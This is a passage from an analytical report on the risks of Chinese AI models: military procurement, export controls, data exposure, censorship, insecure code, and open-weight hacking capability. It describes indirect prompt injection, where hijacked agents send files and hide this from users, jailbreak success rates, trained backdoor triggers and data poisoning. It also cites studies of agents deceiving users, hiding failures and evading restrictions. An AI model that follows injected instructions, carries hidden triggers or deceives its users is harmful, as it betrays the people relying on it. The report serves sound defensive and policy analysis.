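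Chinese officials have also restricted the companies' foreign contacts, mostly without publishing rules. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In January 2026 the commerce ministry opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company, even though its Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore.

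It's often unclear whether a company is obeying an order or being careful. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies refused to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). Observers took the refusal as a sign of a new approach by Beijing. But the advisers arrived just as Washington was accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models, and a company's own lawyers might well have advised against the meeting.

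### What the military has tried to buy

The best public evidence of military interest comes from procurement notices, in which the armed forces describe what they want from suppliers. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists several that the House committees found.

| Date | Models named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Office network, with local adaptation |
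| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building agents on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | Cyber range, including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

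The most worrying of the five notices is the July one for a cyber range, a network on which people practise attacking and defending computers. However, the committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. Some of the other notices describe work that any large organisation might give to a chatbot. The notices show what the military wanted to buy, which may differ from what it received or what worked.

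Research papers suggest more ambitious uses but are less reliable evidence. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a DeepSeek-based planning system. They claimed it could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Speed is easy to achieve with a language model and is no evidence that a commander should trust the assessments.

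### Accusations against DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu

Some American officials accuse the companies of actively helping the military. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and defence industry. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. The number of mentions shows that DeepSeek is popular with military buyers but can't prove that it helped them willingly.

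In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had given China's military customer data and technical help for operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them "complete nonsense". A month later, Moolenaar, Scott and Crawford (2025), who chair congressional committees, urged the defence secretary to add more companies, including DeepSeek, to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. They cited a report that the Pentagon already wanted to add Alibaba, which denies being a military company.

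The House committees allege that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the army's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They understand the bureau's work to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The Cyberspace Force is one of three new forces that answer directly to the Central Military Commission, China's top military command body, as the Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) explains.

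The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, and they did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors might have come to commission hacking tools, buy an office assistant or warn Zhipu about its security. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have better evidence than they published. When the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for aiding military modernisation, the company said the decision had no factual basis.

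If Zhipu did sell to the Chinese army, it would be doing what its American competitors do openly with the US military. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Washington's objection is that Zhipu's customer would be China's military.

### Why an army can use open weights without the developer's help

A military contractor can download a model's weights like anyone else, copy them to a disk and install them on servers that have no connection to the internet. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The contractor can then train the model further on military documents and stop it from refusing certain requests. The developer may never know about this use, because it receives no request, payment or data.

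In 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, a group that included members of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions that they had built from Llama, a model made by the American company Meta. Llama's licence banned military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban. DeepSeek's MIT licence doesn't prohibit military use.

A notice that names DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that the military wants its models, but very poor evidence that the company cooperated. The GLM notice of October 2024 may be the exception. Zhipu kept its best models closed at the time and earned most of its revenue by installing models on clients' own machines, so a military buyer that wanted a more capable model than Zhipu's small open ones would have had to get it from the company or a reseller.

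The military would still benefit from a developer's help. The developer's engineers know how to train the model for a new task without damaging its other abilities, and they could provide an unreleased version or one trained from the start for hacking. A contract with the developer as the seller, or an unpublished model on a military network, would be better evidence of cooperation than the military's use of published weights. Punishing DeepSeek for the military's use of its published weights would not stop that use.

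### The export controls China proposed in October 2026

The Chinese government has begun to worry about the technology its own companies give away. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export-control catalogue. Fourteen would be banned from export and the other 26 would require a licence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data", and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

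The draft export controls are milder for commercial developers than this suggests. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. They also promise simpler licensing for new open-source exports and exempt access through an API, website or app, even if the underlying model contains restricted technology. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. It presents the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

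The exemption for public technology protects the copies that foreigners already have. But a new model is not public until its developer releases it, so officials could review each future flagship before its weights leave the country. The draft therefore gives Beijing some control over whether foreign users of open weights get newer models.

It also would not restrict a foreign company that sends its customers' data to an API in China, but a company that wants the weights of a new model for its own servers might have to wait for Chinese approval. Western security officials would prefer companies to run the models on their own servers rather than send data to China.

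Exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft was published, although public consultation on it did not close until 15 November. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The requirement has not so far stopped a leading company from publishing its best model. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after registration became mandatory.

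Stricter limits remain possible. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. But Beijing also has reason to hold back. In August the Cyberspace Administration published a five-year plan to help Chinese digital and AI companies compete abroad, and companies can hardly win foreign customers with models they aren't allowed to export. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max as a closed model a month after the draft, but keeping it closed was the company's usual practice, and no evidence links the decision to the ministry.

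### Whether the state directed the open strategy

The House committees call open release a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". An analysis in China Brief (2025), a Jamestown Foundation publication, describes a "new national system" in which state institutions, elite laboratories and companies are "mobilized in concert". Official support for open-source technology predates DeepSeek. Luong traces it to the 2017 AI development plan, and the 2021 Five-Year Plan repeated it.

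The dates make it less likely that the state directed the move to open models. In 2017 nobody had yet built a modern large language model, and the open-source platforms that followed were projects such as Baidu's Apollo software for self-driving cars. According to Epoch AI figures that Luong cites, open Chinese models began to outnumber closed ones in 2023, two years before the AI+ plan. By the time the cabinet called for internationally influential projects, R1 was world-famous and Qwen was about to overtake Llama. Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting with China's premier on the day DeepSeek released R1 and one with Xi four weeks later, which suggests that the government was embracing a success it had not planned.

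The companies' behaviour also suggests that state policy has not dictated whether they publish their models' weights. Baidu long defended closed models and did not change course until eight years after the 2017 plan. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed four months after Xi's speech in favour of open source. Neither company appears to have suffered for it, and commercial reasons explain most of the other companies' decisions to publish weights.

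Luong leaves open whether China's approach was a preference or an adaptation to a shortage of chips. For the companies it was probably both, and the state seems to have adopted the strategy once it was working. Official approval still mattered, because a Chinese company would be unlikely to keep publishing its most valuable technology against the government's wishes. The Wire China wrote in July that openness had suited both the industry and Beijing until then. Who decides will first be tested when a company wants to publish a model that the commerce ministry wants to keep in China.

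## Security risks for organisations that use the models

Organisations that use DeepSeek's own app or API send their text to computers in China. They can avoid this by running the downloaded weights themselves or using an American host, but doing so does not change what the model learned in training, including any tendency to write unsafe code.

### Data that reaches Chinese servers

DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. This data includes whatever employees type or upload, such as contracts, source code or medical notes. Chinese intelligence agencies could demand the data under the National Intelligence Law.

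The known lapses are more ordinary, and VentureBeat mentions two from early 2025. The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database of more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. NowSecure, another security company, found weaknesses in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which sent some data unencrypted. American companies make such mistakes too. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. But a European or American customer would find it much harder to audit or sue DeepSeek than OpenAI.

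Customers may not know which company is handling their text. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly relayed some requests to Claude, the text in those requests went to an American company that the customers had no agreement with.

Running the weights privately removes this risk but leaves two smaller ones. A model download can include code that contacts the internet. An agent with access to email or the web can also send data out if someone tricks it.

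### Agents that follow a stranger's instructions

A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts to treat as instructions. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read. Researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. A hijacked agent might forward confidential files and then report to its user that it has finished the task.

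The best-known figures come from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which included tests of both ability and security. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

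*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI tested downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's API, so the result applies to organisations that host the model themselves. The 12-fold ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked, since success rates of 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% would both produce it. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, took the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models.

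Later tests show large differences among American models too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this from the user. Contestants hijacked every model at least once. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

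The contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers rarely can, so the success rates are probably too high for ordinary use. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta worked on the study, but contestants did not know which model they were attacking. Dziemian and colleagues also replayed some of the successful attacks against all the models. These worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% on Opus 4.5, so a developer's training methods evidently matter more than its country.

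Chinese developers also seem to be getting better at making their models resist attacks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against Zhipu's model. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the American closed models. The closed models had their developers' extra filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a customer's own server. The test fairly compares what customers get, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves rather than the filters.

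An organisation that offers the public a chatbot also risks seeing harmful text appear under its own name if the model is easy to jailbreak, meaning that a prompt can get round its refusals. When CAISI used a common jailbreak in the 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

### Slanted and censored answers

A developer can comply with China's content rules for public chatbots by filtering requests and answers in its app or API, or by training the model to avoid certain subjects. An organisation that runs the weights privately avoids the filter, but any such training still affects the model's answers.

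*InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often models go along with harmless political claims and with claims critical of China of the kind found in mainstream Western reporting. For Kimi K3, Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts outright, and overall the model complied with the China-critical claims 64 percentage points less often than with the harmless ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless claims and 18% of the China-critical ones. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical claims (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%).

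A cautious model might refuse political requests about any country, so the most useful comparison is between China and elsewhere. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gives these refusal rates for requests in English:

| Model | Requests about China | Requests about foreign subjects |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% |
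| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% |

Doubao refuses most requests of both kinds, but the other three are selective. Jailbreaks also overcame about three-quarters of the Chinese models' initial refusals in English, compared with 41% for American models.

Wrong answers are harder for users to notice than refusals, which at least show that something is missing. Pan and Xu counted both in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. In Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear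 weapons technology.

The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. Pan and Xu caution that their design can't prove the law caused the censorship. Most of the models they tested date from 2023.

Omissions are even harder to notice. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek returned an error or an empty reply on only 12 of 646 sensitive topics. More often, its final answer left out or reworded facts or criticism that appeared in its written reasoning.

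The models' answers also depend on the language of the question. In a CAISI test published in December 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. American models show a milder version of this. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among these models. This can happen without the developer intending it, because Chinese state media are part of the text that models everywhere learn from.

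Political slant matters a great deal in news summaries, school tutoring or research on Chinese suppliers, but hardly at all in sorting invoices. It is not always obvious which tasks it will affect. DeepSeek, for example, refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

### Code with more flaws for some customers

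CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether irrelevant political details in a request could affect the security of the code R1 wrote. The American security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and added details about the customer, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the details, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model judged how secure the code was, and was right about 91% of the time in a sample that a person also checked.

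Without the added details, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 16% for a Western open-weight model, according to Lawfare. The rate rose about eight percentage points, to 27.2%, when R1 wrote code for an industrial control system in Tibet. Each of the 121 versions produced 250 answers. If those answers were independent, chance alone would put the worst version about six points above the average, so the Tibet result is weak evidence by itself. The pattern across versions is stronger evidence, because R1 wrote significantly less secure code when the details mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

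R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so the refusals came from R1's training and not from an outside filter. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write bad code on purpose. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Researchers have seen similar side effects in other models, where training on one narrow subject changed behaviour on unrelated ones.

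The consulting firm Booz Allen tested newer models in May 2026 for *What's in America's Code?* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130% more vulnerabilities in code for a US government agency than in code for an unspecified customer. The increases for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 20% or less. Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote safer code for the government. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all the models, including Claude.

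The Qwen3-Coder result deserves attention, but the study doesn't support Booz Allen's general conclusion about Chinese models. Kimi's result contradicts it, and because Claude was the only American model tested, the study can't separate the effect of a model's country from that of its developer. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that, because of refusals, only 1,016 of 3,389 runs produced code the firm could score for vulnerabilities. It also says the Chinese models refused every China-related task in one test, but the firm's own average refusal rates range from 8% for DeepSeek to 80% for MiniMax. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

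### Behaviour planted in training

A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase, date or customer's name appears, and then do something harmful. In January 2024 Anthropic researchers reported training a model that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against prompts that triggered it sometimes only taught the model to hide it better.

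Nobody has publicly documented a deliberately planted backdoor of this kind in a major Chinese model. Booz Allen saw no backdoors in the code written by the models it tested and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI doesn't provide such evidence either. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, it concerns distillation rather than dangers to the models' users.

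Failing to find a backdoor proves little, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. If the trigger is four tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, the number of possible triggers is

130,000^4 ≈ 2.9 × 10^20.

At a billion tests a second, trying every candidate trigger would take about 9,000 years. Researchers can also look for traces of a trigger in the weights, but no method can yet guarantee that a large model has no triggers. R1's problem with political phrases was probably accidental and easy to provoke, yet CrowdStrike did not publish its findings until ten months after the model's release.

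There are still reasons to doubt that a Chinese developer would sabotage its published weights. Thousands of outsiders keep copies, so the evidence would be permanent, and discovery would ruin the company's business abroad. Chinese organisations run the same weights and would face the same danger. Sabotage through an API would be safer for the developer, which could change the model for a single customer and change it back afterwards. Customers of closed American models also have to trust their suppliers not to do this.

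Outsiders could also plant a trigger without the developer's knowledge. In October 2025 Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 doctored documents in the training text were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. Any developer that trains on text from the open internet has this problem, whatever its nationality.

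### What a careful organisation can do

For confidential work, the first step is to avoid the Chinese apps and APIs and run the weights privately or through a trusted host. The organisation should download the weights from the developer's official page and inspect any program code that comes with them. Anyone can upload an altered copy elsewhere. If the server can't connect to the internet, a hijacked agent or a model with a hidden trigger can't send data out directly.

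Many agents need a connection to be useful, and even Opus 4.5 sometimes followed hidden instructions, so the software around the model has to limit the damage. An agent that reads email from strangers should not also have the company's passwords, and a person should approve payments and messages to outsiders.

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks can miss problems like R1's. Tests need to be repeated, since the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and flawed code on the next. Booz Allen ran its key tests up to 15 times for this reason. Programmers should review and test the resulting code as they would code from someone they don't know. Automatic scanners help, though the firm says standard ones missed many of the flaws it found.

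Organisations can reduce censorship by training the weights further. Perplexity, an American search company, did this with R1 in February 2025 and published a version that answers questions the original avoided. It is simpler to use a different model for work on Chinese politics.

These precautions won't reveal a well-hidden trigger or a fact that a summary leaves out. How much that matters depends on what the model is used for. If it summarises support cases and can't act on them, a hidden trigger could spoil some summaries. But when a model writes control software for a power grid, one flaw that reviewers miss could cause a blackout, and saving money on tokens is hardly worth that risk.

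## Hacking ability that anyone can download

A company that avoids Chinese models can still be attacked by criminals who use them. Any capable open-weight model poses this danger, wherever it was made, and the most capable ones are Chinese.

### What a developer loses by publishing

If a customer uses a closed model for hacking, the developer can notice the requests, block the account, improve the safeguards and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. Copies run on private machines that the developer can't see, without the filters it uses on its own service. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does affect the copies, but people who have the weights can often undo that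 training.

Hardware is not much of an obstacle either. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that has worried testers most, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 320 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips, which a small criminal group could rent.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

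UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security training, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

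The institute also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers, and the attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier.

UK AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The evidence for the lower figure is stronger because the institute used many more short tasks than simulated networks.

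| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Models from January–September 2025 | Internal tests | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Composite index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |

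CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about how far GLM-5.3 lags behind closed models in hacking ability. Epoch's estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares it with the closed frontier of early 2026, while CAISI's compares it with that of April. Two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came out in between, and UK AISI counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. The two estimates may therefore differ mainly on whether GLM-5.3 has completed that jump. Both are close to the lag in general ability.

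The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. An attacker using a cheaper model with a lower success rate can afford many more attempts.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main test was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model is told about a flaw and gets credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a working attack.

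K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never completed the last stage, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have been less useful to an attacker. K3's safeguards blocked none of its attempts.

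K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If that rate held and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The simulated network has no defenders, and its builders deliberately left a path open for attack. There is also no consequence for actions that would set off alarms, whereas failed attempts on a real network could alert the defenders. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

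### GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find security flaws, on 14 August 2026, four weeks after K3's release. According to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws in Zhipu's own tests, with 84.5% against 83.8%. It was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%, but this was still more than double the score the two governments' institutes had measured for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to develop attacks had more than doubled between the two versions (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

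In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference of six could easily be chance, so the two models were about equal on this test. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

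Fasano and colleagues also tried simple ways of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which worked between 64% and 100% of the time. None worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and sells a closed model, so it benefits if customers and politicians see open weights as dangerous. But CAISI, which sells nothing, also rated GLM-5.3 highly. The security firm Irregular found that the model refused none of its offensive tasks.

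Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, which require a model to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from mistakes. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

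Some tests may make models look better at finding flaws than they are. In a separate exercise, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, remembering the original code from training helped the model spot the change. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the problem affects absolute scores more than the comparison between countries. Such memory wouldn't help much with private software that the model had never seen.

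### The South Korean bank breaches

On 30 September 2026, news emerged that hackers had broken into several South Korean banks. By mid-October, the attacks had affected 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that the attackers had used AI agents. Officials believed the attackers had used ARTEX, a Chinese program that automates security testing (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

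CrowdStrike said the attacker had combined ARTEX with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6. The attacker had worked in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, but the police had not identified anyone when *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) described the findings.

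There is fairly specific evidence that the attacker used Chinese models, though it comes from one company's report. There is much less evidence that the attacks depended on them, because the attacker also had an American model and an American tool. The published findings also don't establish whether the attacker ran downloaded weights or paid for an API. This matters because DeepSeek and Zhipu could have monitored and blocked an API customer. Weak defences at the banks may also have contributed, since regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed.

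The day before CrowdStrike published its report, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects argued that the case for banning open models was weak because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That argument now needs qualifying, but one reported case in roughly the first six weeks is far from the wave of attacks that some people feared. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

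### What the developers do to prevent misuse

Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, giving only selected security partners access during that time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

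These measures did little once the weights were released. The screening and monitoring apply only to Zhipu's own service, and the results from Anthropic and Irregular suggest that the model's refusal training was weak. Two weeks is also very little time to repair software that thousands of organisations run. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

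Moonshot tried to limit what Kimi K3.1 Pro learned about cyberattacks by removing material on them from its training data. By Moonshot's account, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. The previous model had scored only 33%, so the new one was still much better at hacking when Moonshot released it.

Teaching a model knowledge it lacks should be harder than removing its refusals. In August 2025 researchers from UK AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI reported that small models trained without text on biological threats resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject afterwards. The models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. The method may work less well for hacking, because much of the skill comes from understanding ordinary code, which no developer would leave out of the training data for a model it sells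 to programmers. Moonshot's 81% is consistent with this explanation.

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy sets stricter conditions for publishing stronger models. It could go further than either measure, but the company has not yet applied it to a new flagship model.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has outside experts grade companies' safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Chinese developers scored below the three best American ones but about level with the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu and DeepSeek received a D, as did the American companies xAI and Meta, and Alibaba received a D−. The index did not include Moonshot, and its grades predate all the precautions described above.

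By September 2026 Reuters had found at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. But it found no case of such an agent escaping its operators' control on its own, although agents at American companies had done so.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can download the same models, and they need many of the same skills as attackers because they must find a flaw before they can repair it. With access to Mythos Preview, organisations chosen by Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Open weights give other organisations some of this ability. Those organisations can also examine confidential code without sending it to an outside company, and no supplier can cut off their access during an emergency.

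Supporters of open models cite Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after OpenAI's agents accidentally broke into its systems in July 2026. The newsletter article *when guardrails go wrong* presents this as clear evidence that open models make defence easier. The case shows that one defender found an open model useful, but to know whether defenders gain more than attackers, someone would have to count the break-ins that open models helped cause and those they helped prevent.

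Whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on how fast organisations repair their software. A bank with its own security team can use a model to find a flaw and fix it the same week, but a small hospital may wait months for a supplier's update. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders with early access to a closed model have about four to seven months to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a similar model.

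Lawfare argues that keeping such models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle" and that better security should come first. That is probably right over several years, since the ability to hack keeps getting cheaper and copies of the models never disappear. But delaying a release can still prevent attacks over several months if organisations use the time to repair their systems. Zhipu chose a delay of two weeks, which is too short for most of them.

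## What Western governments have done and considered

Western governments have mostly restricted their own use of Chinese models and left private businesses free to use them. An American company can still download Kimi or Qwen and build a product on it. Officials in Washington disagree about whether to discourage this, fund an American alternative or require companies to disclose it.

### Government devices and purchases

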